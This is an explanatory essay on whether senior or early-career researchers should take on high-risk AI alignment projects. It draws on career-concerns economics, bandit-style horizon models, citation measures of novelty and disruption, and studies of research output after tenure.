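# Should Senior or Early-Career Researchers Take On the Riskiest Alignment Research?

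## What is a high-risk alignment project, and who counts as senior?

Alignment research is work on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what their designers and users intend. This is difficult because developers don't write out a model's goals directly. They train a large neural network on examples and on ratings of its answers, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the behaviour looks right. A network can pass every test its developers think of and still act differently in a situation they never tried. Some alignment researchers look for better ways to supervise training. Others work on interpretability, which means working out what computations go on inside a network, or design tests to expose hidden misbehaviour. A smaller group works on mathematical theory. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, nonprofit organisations and universities, and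 few people did this work full-time before the mid-2010s.

Some alignment projects will probably fail but would matter a great deal if they succeeded. Funders, research managers and students choosing a thesis topic have to decide whether these projects should go to established researchers, whose careers can survive a failure, or to people at the start of their careers, who may be less tied to old commitments. Alignment research is too young for its own record to settle this, so most of the evidence comes from older sciences.

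### High-risk and incremental projects

A high-risk project is one that will probably fail but would be worth far more than ordinary work if it succeeded. "Risk" here means the chance of failure, not the dangers of AI. An incremental project is one that will likely produce a modest, publishable result.

The Alignment Research Center, a small American nonprofit, has spent years on a high-risk project. Its researchers want a mathematical theory that would explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights, precisely enough that a computer could use the explanation to estimate how often the network would do something disastrous, even if it never did so in testing. Developers have nothing like this today, and such a theory may well be impossible for networks as large as the ones companies now build.

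One example of an incremental project is another test of the sparse autoencoder, a known interpretability tool. Researchers train this network to describe another network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, many of which a person can recognise and name. A typical study tests whether these features help with a new task, such as spotting false statements, and compares the results with those of a simpler method. Researchers have run many such comparisons, and they can usually write one up within months, whatever the result.

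Suppose the theory has a 5% chance of success, the test has a 90% chance, and a successful theory would be worth 100 times as much to the field as a successful test. The theory is then worth more than five times as much on average (5 against 0.9), but the person who works on it has a 95% chance of ending up with little to show for it.

The line between the two kinds is blurry. A team that fails to find a general theory may still publish useful results about very small networks, and it was uncertain whether sparse autoencoders would work before they became a standard tool. Where the line falls also depends on the odds and values one assigns, and alignment researchers disagree about how much ambitious work their field needs. Projects usually belong to a research programme, which is a connected line of projects built on one idea of how to solve a problem. Alignment researchers often call this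 an agenda, and a high-risk project is often the first in one.

### Four meanings of "senior"

"Senior" can refer to a researcher's biological age, career age (years since their first publication or doctorate), time in the field, or job security. Someone with little or no earlier work in a field is a newcomer to it, whatever their age. Job security means being assured of an income and a post even if a project fails, and its strongest form is tenure, a professor's permanent appointment.

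These often occur together, which is why one word covers them all. In alignment research, a person can easily have one without the others, as three hypothetical examples show.

| | Biological age | Career age | Time in alignment research | Job security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics professor who has just changed subject | 50 | 24 years | under a year | tenure |
| Independent researcher | 28 | 1 year | 6 years | six-month grants |
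| Team leader at an AI company | 36 | 12 years | 4 years | high salary, but the company can dismiss her at short notice |

The physicist is senior by every measure except knowledge of the alignment literature. The independent researcher began posting results on an online forum at 22 and published his first formal paper last year. He has worked on alignment for six years longer than the physicist, but a failed project could leave him unable to pay rent by spring. The team leader directs other people's work and has savings, but she could lose her job in the company's next reorganisation.

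Here, a senior researcher is an established researcher who directs others' work and usually has a secure position. An early-career researcher is a student, fellow, postdoc or new hire without a secure position. Each label combines several of the four properties, and different studies address different ones. Studies of tenure concern job security and provide little evidence about whether researchers have fewer new ideas at 50. Studies of the age at which scientists make discoveries concern biological or career age. If job security turned out to be what matters, a funder could give a 28-year-old a five-year contract without considering his age.

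Large studies of scientists mostly rely on career age, the time since a researcher's first publication, because publication databases do not record birth dates. Kwiek and Roszka (2022), in *Academic vs. biological age in research on academic careers*, tested this substitute on 20,569 Polish scientists and scholars with doctorates, using birth dates from a national register and first publication dates from Scopus, a large index of academic journals. The correlation between career age and biological age was 0.90 in immunology and microbiology and 0.89 in chemistry, but 0.49 in psychology and 0.35 in the arts and humanities. For countries whose scholars began publishing internationally only recently, Kwiek and Roszka suggest that career age should ideally be used as a substitute only in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine. Career age probably works less well for alignment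 research than for chemistry, because alignment draws people from philosophy as well as computer science, and much of its early work appeared on forums that journal indexes leave out.

Time in the field is the only one of the four properties that a researcher can choose to reset. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that each move into an unfamiliar field makes a scientist an "intellectual newcomer" again, at any career age, with new collaborators and a weaker attachment to the ideas they were trained in. If this is right, a 50-year-old physicist who moves into alignment may also have the freshness that people credit to youth.

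### Who chooses, who works and who pays

"Taking on" a risky project also means choosing it, doing the work, and bearing the consequences if it fails, and different people may do each of these.

In a university laboratory, the person who chooses a risky project is often not the one who does the work or bears most of the loss if it fails. A professor picks a daring topic, and a doctoral student works on it for four years. If it fails, the professor can report other students' papers to the funder, but the student enters the job market with no publications. At a company, a team leader may set the direction while engineers run the experiments. The employer absorbs much of the loss by paying salaries throughout, though a failed project may still cost people promotions or the team its budget. An independent researcher on a six-month grant chooses the project, does the work and bears nearly all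 the personal loss. The physicist also chooses and does the work, but her university bears the financial loss from a failure because it must go on employing her.

"Senior researchers should carry the risk" could mean that they should select the projects, work on the projects themselves, or protect the early-career researchers who do. Someone could consistently accept one of these and reject the other two.

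### How citation studies measure bold work

No database lists which scientists attempted high-risk projects, and failed attempts often produce no paper. Researchers who study science therefore infer risk-taking from published papers and the citations between them. They commonly use three measures, which are hit papers, novelty and disruption.

A hit paper is among the most cited in its field and year, but the cut-off varies by study. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013) uses the top 5% of its whole data set, based on citations over the first eight years. Other studies use the top 1% or 10%.

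Novelty means linking ideas that have not been linked before. Studies usually detect it from a paper's reference list, assuming that a paper citing two journals that are rarely or never cited together is joining two bodies of knowledge. Uzzi and his co-authors compared how often each pair of journals was cited together with how often chance would predict. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, used a stricter test and counted only pairs that no paper since 1980 had cited together. Each new pair gets a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the less the two journals overlap in the other journals they are usually cited with. A paper's novelty is the sum of these scores.

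Their worked example is a 2004 paper by Denk and Horstmann, who built a microscope that photographs the surface of a block of tissue, shaves off a thin slice and photographs the next layer. A computer can then use the images to reconstruct the wiring between nerve cells. The paper cites 19 indexed journals, which make 171 possible pairs. Nine pairs were new, each joining *Nature Materials* to a journal in neuroscience, cell biology or physiology. The paper's total score was 8.99, close to the maximum for nine pairs, which put it in the top 1% of its field for novelty. Among research articles from 2001, 89% made no new pair.

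Highly novel papers nearly fit the definition of a high-risk project. Wang and colleagues found that they were more likely than other papers to be among the most cited and among the least cited. In a summary on Social Science Space, a website for social scientists, they reported that the spread of citations was 15% higher for highly novel papers than for papers with no novelty, and that the odds of reaching the top 1% of their field and year were 40% higher. Recognition also comes late. The Denk and Horstmann paper, published in 2004, did not enter the top 1% by citations in biology until 2012, by which time a researcher on short contracts would have needed several new jobs.

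However, unusual combinations do not do well on their own. In Uzzi and his colleagues' data on 17.9 million papers, 9.1% of papers that combined a very conventional set of references with a few unusual pairings became hits. Among papers with unusual pairings but no conventional core, 5.3% became hits, barely above the 5% expected by definition.

Disruption is the degree to which later papers cite a paper without citing the work it built on. If they cite the new paper alone, it seems to have taken the place of its predecessors; if they keep citing both, it has added to them. Leibel and Bornmann (2023), in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, set out the standard formula. Call the paper under study the focal paper, and sort later papers into three groups:

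- F is the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The index is then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose two later papers cite only the focal paper, one cites it together with its references, and none cites the references alone. Then D = (2 − 1) / (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.33, which counts as disruptive. If seven further papers cite only the references, the top of the fraction stays the same and the bottom grows to 10, so D falls to 0.1: the older work is still in use, and the focal paper has displaced less of it. The first of these cases comes from Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, who point out that nobody would call a paper with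 three citations a breakthrough.

Two physics papers with similar numbers of citations show what the index adds to a plain citation count. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared a paper by Bak and colleagues that introduced the theory of self-organised criticality with the paper by Davis and colleagues that reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, a long-predicted state of matter, in sodium atoms. Most later papers that cited the Bak paper did not cite its references, since it had opened a new subject. Later papers almost always cited the Davis paper together with earlier work, since it had achieved something that physicists already knew to look for. The Davis paper still won Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, so excellent research can have a low score. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index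 Measures Displacement*, interpret the index more narrowly, as a measure of whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles.

A paper can score high on novelty and low on disruption, or the reverse. Novelty depends only on the reference list, so an analyst can compute it on the day the paper appears. Disruption depends on how other scientists use the paper over the following years, so a paper that cites a strange combination of work will never be meaningfully disruptive if everyone ignores it.

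Both measures need care when applied to AI research. Wu et al. found that small teams produced more disruptive papers than large ones in 90% of disciplines. The only consistent exceptions were disciplines such as engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly in conference proceedings, which the database did not cover. Machine learning is one of those fields, and alignment research appears in journals even less often.

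### The two answers

People who would give high-risk projects to senior researchers argue first that senior researchers can better withstand failure. A researcher with a secure post can spend five years on an idea that fails and still have an income, students and a reputation. Long experience should also have improved their research taste, meaning their judgement about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing, which ought to help them tell promising risky ideas from hopeless ones. On this view, early-career researchers do better to learn the craft on incremental projects and take on high-risk ones once a failure would do less harm to their careers.

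Those who favour early-career researchers argue that deep expertise, or long investment in one approach, can make a researcher less flexible, an effect known as entrenchment. Someone starting out has no research programme to defend, no staff whose salaries depend on it, and decades left to build on a success. On this view, early-career researchers should try the boldest ideas before their commitments become hard to change, and funders and employers should ensure that a failure does not end their careers.

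## In theory, who can better afford a project that will probably fail?

Economic theory has an argument for each group. The insurance argument favors senior researchers. Employers find it hard to tell an unlucky worker from a weak one, so a failure does more damage to someone with no record than to someone with a long one. The horizon argument favors early-career researchers, because information is more valuable to people who have longer to use it.

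### Why failure costs an unproven researcher more

The insurance argument rests on career concerns, meaning how workers' worries about later jobs affect what they do in their present one. The economist Bengt Holmström developed the standard model in a 1982 paper, later published in a journal as *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999). In the model, nobody knows how able a new worker is, including the worker. Employers see results, which depend on ability, effort and luck, and revise their estimate of the worker's ability after each one. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrected some mathematical errors but left Holmström's results qualitatively unchanged.

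When ability and luck both follow a bell curve, an employer's estimate of a candidate's ability is a weighted average of a first impression and the candidate's project results. If the first impression counts as much as one result, the first result makes up half of the employer's new estimate, and the twentieth makes up 1/21 of it, about 5%. A failed project therefore changes an employer's opinion of a student with no other results much more than it changes their opinion of a professor with nineteen earlier ones.

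Holmström showed that career concerns can help or harm an employer, depending on how closely the things that build a worker's reputation match the things that the employer wants. High-risk research is a case where they come apart. Imagine a postdoc who wants a permanent job and can choose between two projects. The ordinary one gives her an 80% chance of the job. The high-risk one succeeds 10% of the time. If it succeeds she gets the job for certain, and if it fails she gets it 30% of the time, so her overall chance is

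0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

A success is worth 20 to the field, and the ordinary project is worth 1. The high-risk project is therefore worth 2 on average, so the field would like her to take it. But taking it would more than halve her chance of a job, so she could refuse without being timid or short-sighted. A senior researcher with a secure post keeps it whether or not the project succeeds, and can choose between the projects on their merits.

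The postdoc would be indifferent only if her chance of a job after a failure, q, satisfied 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.8, which gives q = 0.78. People who failed at a hard project would have to be almost as employable as people who finished an ordinary one. If q stays at 30%, raising the rewards for success is a poor substitute. Success already guarantees her the job, so the extra prize would have to be worth 4.3 more jobs. Safer "risky" projects don't help much either, because she would only accept one with at least a 71% chance of success, which is no longer high-risk.

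Insurance of this kind raises the average number of jobs per high-risk project from 0.37 to 0.8, so the field has to supply an extra 0.43 of a job to gain one extra unit of research. This is worthwhile as long as a job costs the field less than about 2.3 times the value of an ordinary project. The people who get those jobs will also go on to do useful work, which offsets some of that cost.

The result depends on the ordinary project offering good job prospects, because someone with bad prospects has little to lose by taking a risk. If the job market were so poor that the ordinary project led to a job only 35% of the time, the postdoc would do better with the high-risk project, at 37%.

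How much a failed project hurts a postdoc's career also depends on whether employers know how hard it was. Suppose half of all postdocs are strong. Strong postdocs complete ordinary projects 95% of the time and weaker ones 65% of the time, while on the high-risk project they succeed 12% and 8% of the time. An employer who knows how hard the project was should lower the probability that a candidate who failed is strong only from 50% to 49%, since nearly everyone fails. An employer who mistakes it for an ordinary project would lower it to 12.5%. Much of the penalty for failure could therefore come from employers misjudging the difficulty of what the candidate tried. A funder could reduce that penalty without paying anyone's salary, for example by publishing an estimate of a project's odds before the work starts.

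### Paying people to explore

Even a well-informed employer has to worry about shirking too. If a postdoc whose project fails has a 78% chance of a job, so does one who chose a risky topic and then did nothing for two years. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies how an employer should pay people when they could shirk.

His model has two periods. In each one, the worker can shirk, use a conventional method with a known chance of success, or try a new method with an unknown chance. At the start, the new method looks worse than the conventional one, but a single success would make it look better. The employer can see whether the worker succeeded but not which option the worker chose.

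If the employer wants conventional work, ordinary performance pay is best, with a reward for success in each period and nothing for failure. The best contract for exploration pays nothing for success in the first period, because the conventional method is more likely to produce an early success and a reward would tempt the worker to use it. It pays for success in the second period, however the first went, and in some cases it also pays for failure in the first.

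Paying for early failure can make sense because an early failure can be evidence that the researcher took a risk. Suppose she chooses between the mathematical theory, with a 5% chance of success, and the sparse autoencoder test, with a 90% chance. She is 9.5 times as likely to fail at first on the theory (95% against 10%) and much less likely to succeed twice in a row (at most 5% against 81%). An early failure is therefore good evidence that she chose the theory, and two successes are evidence that she chose the test. Manso calls exploration radical when an early failure is the stronger sign of it, and moderate when two successes are. When exploration is radical and conventional work is easy enough to be tempting, the cheapest contract pays for early failure. People who shirk also fail, so the employer has to combine this payment with a delayed reward for lasting success.

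Under such a contract, a worker who succeeds and then fails earns less than one who fails and then succeeds, and can even earn less than one who fails twice. Manso's workers are neutral about risk, so they need the safety net only because the conventional method would otherwise be the better choice for them.

To motivate exploration efficiently, an employer has to be able to promise pay over both periods. A series of short contracts works as well as a long one for conventional work, but for exploration it always costs more and sometimes fails entirely, because the worker uses the conventional method if early success is rewarded and shirks if early failure is rewarded. An alignment funder who offers only six-month grants can therefore fund incremental projects efficiently but may be unable to get high-risk ones at any price.

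The other result, on dismissal, supports job security less than people sometimes assume. The threat of being fired after a failure discourages shirking, but it also pushes people towards safe methods. Which effect is stronger depends on how much effort the new method demands compared with the conventional one, so the best contract for exploration sometimes includes more firing than would otherwise make sense. Unconditional security is the right policy only if playing safe is a bigger danger than shirking. That seems plausible for people who chose a research career, but Manso's model can't show whether it is true.

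Some experimental evidence supports this. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, compared incentive schemes in a laboratory where participants looked for a good business strategy. Participants whose scheme tolerated early failure and rewarded later success explored more, and were more likely to discover a new strategy, than those on a fixed wage or standard performance pay. The threat of termination could undermine exploration, but a generous payment on dismissal reduced this effect. A laboratory session is very different from a five-year research project, but the experiment isolates the effect of the contract.

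None of this depends on age. Seniority matters only because senior researchers are more likely to already have something like this contract, such as tenure or a long grant.

### Bold beginners and cautious veterans

Career concerns can make newcomers bold rather than cautious. Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to look like a fast learner. A manager with good private information has reason to depart from the common view, so observers take a large departure as a sign of talent. New managers therefore exaggerate what they know and act too boldly. Later, changing course on new evidence would mean admitting that their earlier judgement was poor, so experienced managers stick to their old investments when they should revise them. Both effects come purely from the manager's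 wish to seem competent and don't depend on how the employer structures rewards.

This complicates the insurance argument without simply reversing it. The young managers in this model take risks to impress people, and some of those risks are bad. The old managers resist changing direction, which is different from avoiding risk, because a veteran who made a risky bet ten years ago might defend it for too long.

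Whether newcomers are bold or cautious seems to depend on what their employers judge. A striking proposal can make someone's reputation if employers judge decisions before the results are in, but caution is better for a career if they wait for results and punish bad ones. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, tracked the risks taken by 453 managers of American share funds in the early 1990s and what happened to their jobs. They checked where each manager went after leaving a fund, to separate dismissals from promotions.

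Younger fund managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs over poor returns, as Holmström's model would predict. A young manager's chance of dismissal rose steeply as returns fell below par but hardly changed above it, so an excellent year gave little more protection than a decent one, and postdocs face the same lopsided odds. Young managers were also more likely to be dismissed if their choice of industries was far from that of similar funds, even when performance was the same. They responded by holding more conventional portfolios and taking less of the risk that comes from a fund's own choices rather than the whole market, as the insurance argument would suggest.

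The study is good evidence that career concerns can make young professionals cautious, and in this industry unusual choices did not help a young manager's reputation. It is weaker evidence about scientists. Fund managers produce a measurable result every month, and those in this sample had more to lose than to gain because dismissals were more than five times as common as promotions (15.5% against 2.8% of yearly observations). A scientist can gain much more from a major discovery. Chevalier and Ellison point out that the pattern of dismissals could also arise because older managers are harder to remove for reasons unrelated to their record.

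Career concerns can also distort a risky project after it has begun. The economists Halac and Kremer point out that a manager who learns privately that a project is going badly may put off quitting if admitting failure would hurt his reputation. The postdoc who took the high-risk project is in that position. If her chance of a job falls to 30% on the day she gives up, she has a reason to keep going for another year. Insurance would make it easier for her both to start the project and to abandon it.

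### The value of finding out early

The horizon argument comes from a puzzle about slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler can play a machine whose odds she knows or one whose odds she doesn't. The unknown machine may pay less on average, but she can learn from playing it whether to continue. That information is worth more when she has more plays left. In a bandit problem, exploration means trying the uncertain option and exploitation means staying with the known one.

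In 1984 the economist Robert Miller applied this reasoning to the choice of occupation. If two occupations offer the same expected return, a young worker should start in the riskier one, because she will learn sooner whether she has an unusual talent for it and can leave if she doesn't.

A researcher with more years left in her career has more time to benefit if a risky project succeeds. In a simple example, ordinary work produces 1 unit a year, and a researcher can instead spend one year testing an approach that has a 10% chance of raising her output to 5 units a year. She produces nothing during the test and returns to ordinary work if it fails, so her expected output afterwards is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 units a year. With T years left in her career, she should expect 1.4(T − 1) units if she runs the test and T if she doesn't, so testing has the higher expected output only if T is greater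 than 3.5. With two years left, she should expect 1.4 units from testing and 2 from ordinary work. With thirty years left, the figures are 40.6 and 30.

A threshold of 3.5 years isn't much of a case for youth. A 55-year-old clears it easily. She should even test a second approach if the first fails, and then a third, for as long as she has untried ideas with the same odds and more than 3.5 years to go. The horizon argument gains force when tests are slow or success is unlikely. If a test takes k years and has a chance p of success, it pays when (1 + 4p)(T − k) is greater than T, which gives these thresholds:

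| Length of the test | Chance of success | Years the researcher must have left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 3.5 |
| 1 year | 2% | 13.5 |
| 5 years | 10% | 17.5 |
| 5 years | 2% | 67.5 |

A 60-year-old with ten working years left should attempt only the quick test with good odds. A 30-year-old should be willing to attempt the first three. Nobody should attempt the five-year test with a 2% chance of success if all that counts is what she can do with the result herself. On this reasoning, early-career researchers have an advantage on projects in the middle of the range, and nobody takes on the most ambitious ones.

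*Research Productivity over the Life Cycle* (Levin and Stephan, 1991) followed American scientists with doctorates over time to separate the effect of ageing from differences between generations. In five of the six areas studied, publishing changed with age as it would if scientists treated research partly as an investment and did less of it as they had less time left to benefit. The exception was particle physics, where scientists often speak of being on a "religious quest" and the evidence suggested that hopes of a later return didn't drive the work. The study measured how much scientists published, not how risky their work was, so it supports the investment motive but doesn't show that older scientists give up risky projects in particular.

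Even a researcher with forty years ahead of her may do better to learn the craft before taking on a risky project. The economists Boyan Jovanovic and Yaw Nyarko argued in the 1990s that people usually learn by mastering simple tasks first, so difficult and risky work should come late in a career. Suppose that a beginner tests approaches badly and finds a good one only half as often as an experienced researcher, so that her chance of success is 5%, and that five years of ordinary work would raise it to 10%. With T years left, she can expect 1.2(T − 1) units if she tests at once and 5 + 1.4(T − 6) if she waits, so waiting is better when T is greater than 11. With forty years left, she can expect 52.6 units if she waits and 46.8 if she doesn't.

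People with a long horizon therefore have reason to take risks at some point, and to prepare for them first. It makes sense for people with little time to take the risk immediately. With eight years left, for example, testing at once yields 8.4 units, ordinary work yields 8, and waiting yields 7.8. Skill will matter more in some projects than in others. A beginner may run an unusual experiment as well as anyone but be much worse at judging which one to run.

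### Whose horizon matters?

So far we have assumed that only the researcher uses what she finds. That assumption fits Miller's workers, since nobody else can use the discovery that one of them has a gift for plumbing. But other people can use a scientific discovery after the discoverer has retired.

Manso makes a version of this point about teams. In his basic two-period case, if the conventional method succeeds with probability a, and the new method would succeed with probability b after one success, it is worth trying the new method when its initial chance of success is at least

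a / (1 + n(b − a))

with n = 1, for the one later period in which the worker can use it. Take a = 0.5 and b = 0.9. The new method is then worth trying if its first attempt has a 36% chance. A worker with nine later periods would accept an 11% chance. A team of ten with only one later period would accept 10% for the member who tries it, since all ten can switch if it works. What matters is the number of later uses, and it makes no difference whether one person uses the method ten times or ten people use it once.

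Counting the benefit to colleagues changes the result for a researcher close to retirement. If she has two years left and counts only her own work, she gives up 1 unit to run the one-year test and can expect 0.4 back. If five colleagues would each use a successful approach for ten years, the expected return rises by 20 units. Even the five-year test with a 2% chance of success, which isn't worthwhile for any individual counting only their own work, would break even after 62.5 researcher-years of use. A field of 50 people would reach that in fifteen months.

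If we count a discovery's value to everyone who uses it, the discoverer's age hardly matters. The choice between a senior researcher and a beginner then depends mainly on how much other work the field loses while they run the test and on their chance of success. Suppose a senior researcher's ordinary year is worth 3 units and a beginner's is worth 1. The field loses 2 more units if the senior researcher runs the test, which favours the beginner. But if the discovery would be worth 100 units to the field, a senior researcher only needs a chance of success 2 percentage points higher than the beginner's to make up for that loss. The more valuable the discovery, the more the choice depends on who is most likely to make it, and the less it depends on the value of their time.

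A discoverer's remaining years may still matter. Others have to notice the discovery, believe it and learn to use it, and some of the skill involved may be hard to write down. That can take years, as it did with Denk and Horstmann's microscope paper, and a 30-year-old has more time than someone about to retire to train people and argue for the idea. But if AI progress leaves only a few years in which alignment research can make a difference, as some forecasts imply, T shrinks for everyone, whatever their age.

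Incentives remain a problem too, because the 20 units of benefit go to the colleagues. Particle physicists who care about the answer for its own sake might run the test anyway, and so might an alignment researcher who cares more about the outcome than about her career. Others would have little reason to. In Holmström's model, people may work too hard when young to build a reputation, then slack off when old because they have less reputation left to build. A professor two years from retirement loses nothing by taking on the high-risk project, or by doing nothing.

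## Do researchers take more risks once their jobs are secure?

If the insurance argument is right, researchers should take more risks once they can no longer lose their jobs over a failure. American universities are a good place to check this because tenure changes a professor's job security all at once. An assistant professor is usually on probation for six or seven years, then either gets tenure or has to leave. Just after getting tenure, she has the same skills and interests as before but much less to fear from a failed project.

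Theory doesn't settle what she will do next, because in Manso's model removing the threat of dismissal makes both exploring and shirking more attractive.

### Economists after tenure

Brogaard, Engelberg and Van Wesep (2018), in *Do Economists Swing for the Fences after Tenure?*, used CVs and archived department websites to identify everyone who worked in the top 50 American economics and finance departments between 1996 and 2014. Of these 2,763 people, 2,092 eventually received tenure. The main analysis covers the 980 whose work they could follow from five years before tenure to ten years after. They counted papers in 51 leading journals, split credit equally among coauthors, and defined a hit as a paper among the 10% most cited of its year.

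Output peaked around the year of tenure. Over the next two years, the professors' publications and hits both fell by about 30%. Over the eight years after that, publications fell by another 15% and hits by another 35%. Ten years after tenure, a professor was publishing about 40% fewer papers and about 55% fewer hits a year than at the peak. The chance that any one of her papers would be a hit fell from 20% to 15%. Papers in the least-cited 10% became 35% more common between the second and tenth years after tenure.

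The drop in the first two years is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, because universities give tenure to people who have just done well. Suppose a hundred equally able assistant professors each have an even chance of producing a hit before their review, and the university keeps only the fifty who do. Over the next period of the same length, about twenty-five of those fifty will produce another. The number of hits has halved, although nobody has changed how they work. Professors also try to publish as many papers as possible before the review, which leaves fewer for the years after it. Brogaard and colleagues therefore put more weight on the later eight years, when the papers that won tenure had long been published.

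They also tested several innocent explanations for the later decline. If professors were simply past their best age, their output should peak at a fixed number of years after the doctorate. But those who received tenure in their fifth year peaked in the fifth year, and those who received it in their seventh peaked around the seventh, although the pattern was less clear for the smaller groups with later tenure. If committee work were taking up their time, they would presumably drop their least promising projects first, so weak papers should have become rarer. If bold papers take longer to win recognition, the decline should disappear among professors who received tenure by 1994, since their papers had at least ten years to collect citations. It didn't, and it was also present at the most prestigious universities:

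| Professors | Change in papers per year, from year 2 to year 10 after tenure | Change in hits per year over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| All 980 | −15% | −35% |
| Started at one of ten elite universities | −15% | −35% |
| Received tenure by 1994 | −15% | −35% |
| Received tenure at a US public university | −16% | −44% |
| Received tenure at a US private university | −12% | −32% |

Brogaard and colleagues conclude that economists take fewer risks once they have tenure.

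### Why a failed risk can look like idleness

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In a 2017 draft, Brogaard and colleagues set out their test: if professors took more risks, both hits and poorly cited papers should become more common. By the same reasoning, both should become rarer if professors took fewer risks. In fact, hits became rarer and poorly cited papers became more common, which looks more like a fall in quality than a change in risk in either direction. Some of the explanations they suggest, such as professors promoting new papers less at conferences and seminars, have little to do with risk.

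Hits can fall even if professors take much bigger risks. The test assumes that riskier projects earn as many citations on average as safe ones, with more variation. But high-risk projects usually fail, often without producing a paper. Suppose a professor completes 40 ordinary projects before tenure, producing 40 papers, of which 8 are hits and 4 are among the least cited. After tenure she does 20 ordinary projects and 20 high-risk ones. The ordinary projects produce 20 papers, of which 4 are hits and 2 are among the least cited. Of the high-risk projects, 1 becomes a hit, 10 lead to minor papers, 4 of them among the least cited, and 9 lead to nothing. Her total after tenure is 31 papers, of which 5 are hits and 6 are among the least cited.

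Like the economists, she now publishes fewer papers, a smaller share of them are hits, and more of them are hardly ever cited. Yet she has moved half of her work into high-risk projects, and if her one success was worth as much as a hundred ordinary papers, the field is far better off. Someone who saw only her list of publications might conclude that she had stopped trying. Researchers who study tenure therefore have the same difficulty as the employers in Manso's model in telling risk-taking from a lack of effort.

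Brogaard and colleagues' data can limit this possibility but can't rule it out. They repeated the analysis with the 5% most cited papers and found nearly the same decline, 29% over two years and a further 32% over eight. However, about one in fourteen of these professors' papers met this standard, so a rare and enormous success would hardly affect the count. They also found that, after allowing for differences between people and for years of experience, tenured professors were no more likely than untenured ones to publish with a new co-author, in a new journal or in a new subject area. This is better evidence against hidden risk-taking, because it doesn't depend on whether the papers succeeded. But the measure is crude. It would miss a labour economist who tried a daring new method and published it in her usual journal, as well as any attempt that led to no paper.

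To find out whether researchers with secure jobs explore more, it helps to look at what their papers are about, as well as how often those papers are cited.

### Tenure across fifteen disciplines

Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this for a much larger group in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, which later appeared in the journal PNAS. They started with a register of about 314,000 professors at American universities that award doctorates, and identified those promoted from assistant to associate professor, which usually brings tenure, between 2012 and 2015. After linking these people to publication records and leaving out the humanities and particle physics, they had 12,611 professors in 15 disciplines, whom they followed from five years before the promotion to five years after.

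The average professor published more and more until the year before tenure and then levelled off, but the pattern after tenure varied by discipline. Publication rates fell in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, which agrees with the evidence on economists. They stayed close to their peak in the other ten disciplines, including biology and chemistry, and most professors in these ten published more after tenure than before. Very few people in any discipline stopped publishing.

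Tripodi and colleagues link the difference to how laboratories are organized. Researchers in the ten disciplines with stable output mostly work in large teams, in which a professor raises grant money and employs doctoral students and postdocs. These disciplines also have more papers with very junior co-authors and fewer single-author papers. Tripodi and colleagues don't identify why this keeps output up, but one plausible reason is that tenure protects only part of a laboratory scientist's work. A tenured biologist keeps her salary if a project fails, but she still has to win the next grant to pay her team, and her students still need publications to find jobs. A tenured mathematician depends much less on grants for staff, so tenure makes her more fully secure.

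To separate tenure from career age, the researchers grouped professors by how long after the doctorate they received tenure, from 6 years to 14. If career age caused the levelling-off, it would happen at about the same time after the doctorate in every group. Instead, each group levelled off when it received tenure. The researchers then looked at people on other kinds of contract: people with doctorates from the same year and subfield who had not received tenure, people who had moved to Britain, France or Germany, people who worked for American government agencies, and people in non-tenure-track posts at two large universities. Publication rates in these groups changed smoothly, without the sharp break. Ageing alone can't easily explain the break, but people on the tenure track are a select group, so the comparison can't show how tenure would affect everyone else.

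### How much bolder does the research become?

Tripodi and colleagues looked for two kinds of exploration, the first being work on a topic new to the professor. For each of the 8,963 people with at least five papers before tenure and at least five after, they linked papers that shared references and used an algorithm to sort them into topics. About two-thirds of professors took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one. Almost everyone kept at least one earlier topic. The number of papers on old topics rose and then fell in every discipline, so new topics account for the stable output in laboratory disciplines.

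The two-thirds figure is less striking than it sounds, because many active researchers will start something new in any five-year period, and the comparisons with people on other contracts cover publication rates, not topics. It does show that professors rarely use tenure to abandon their earlier work for a single risky project. They add a new project to their existing ones, which limits what they lose if it fails.

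The other kind of exploration is work that is new to science. To measure this, Tripodi and colleagues used Uzzi and colleagues' scores for pairs of cited journals, which are negative when a pair appears together less often than chance would predict. They classed a paper as novel if the 10th-percentile score among its pairs was below zero.

The share of novel papers rose only slightly after tenure. The researchers compared each professor's papers with the same professor's earlier ones in the same subfield and found that a paper was 1.6 percentage points more likely to be novel after tenure. When they compared papers within the same journal, the increase was 0.7 points, so more than half of the difference comes from professors publishing in different journals, where unusual combinations of references are more common. These estimates are precise because they draw on more than 400,000 papers.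 Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025), an article from the business school where several of the researchers work, describes professors as "much more likely" to do research that is new to science after tenure, which is a stronger claim than the regression supports.

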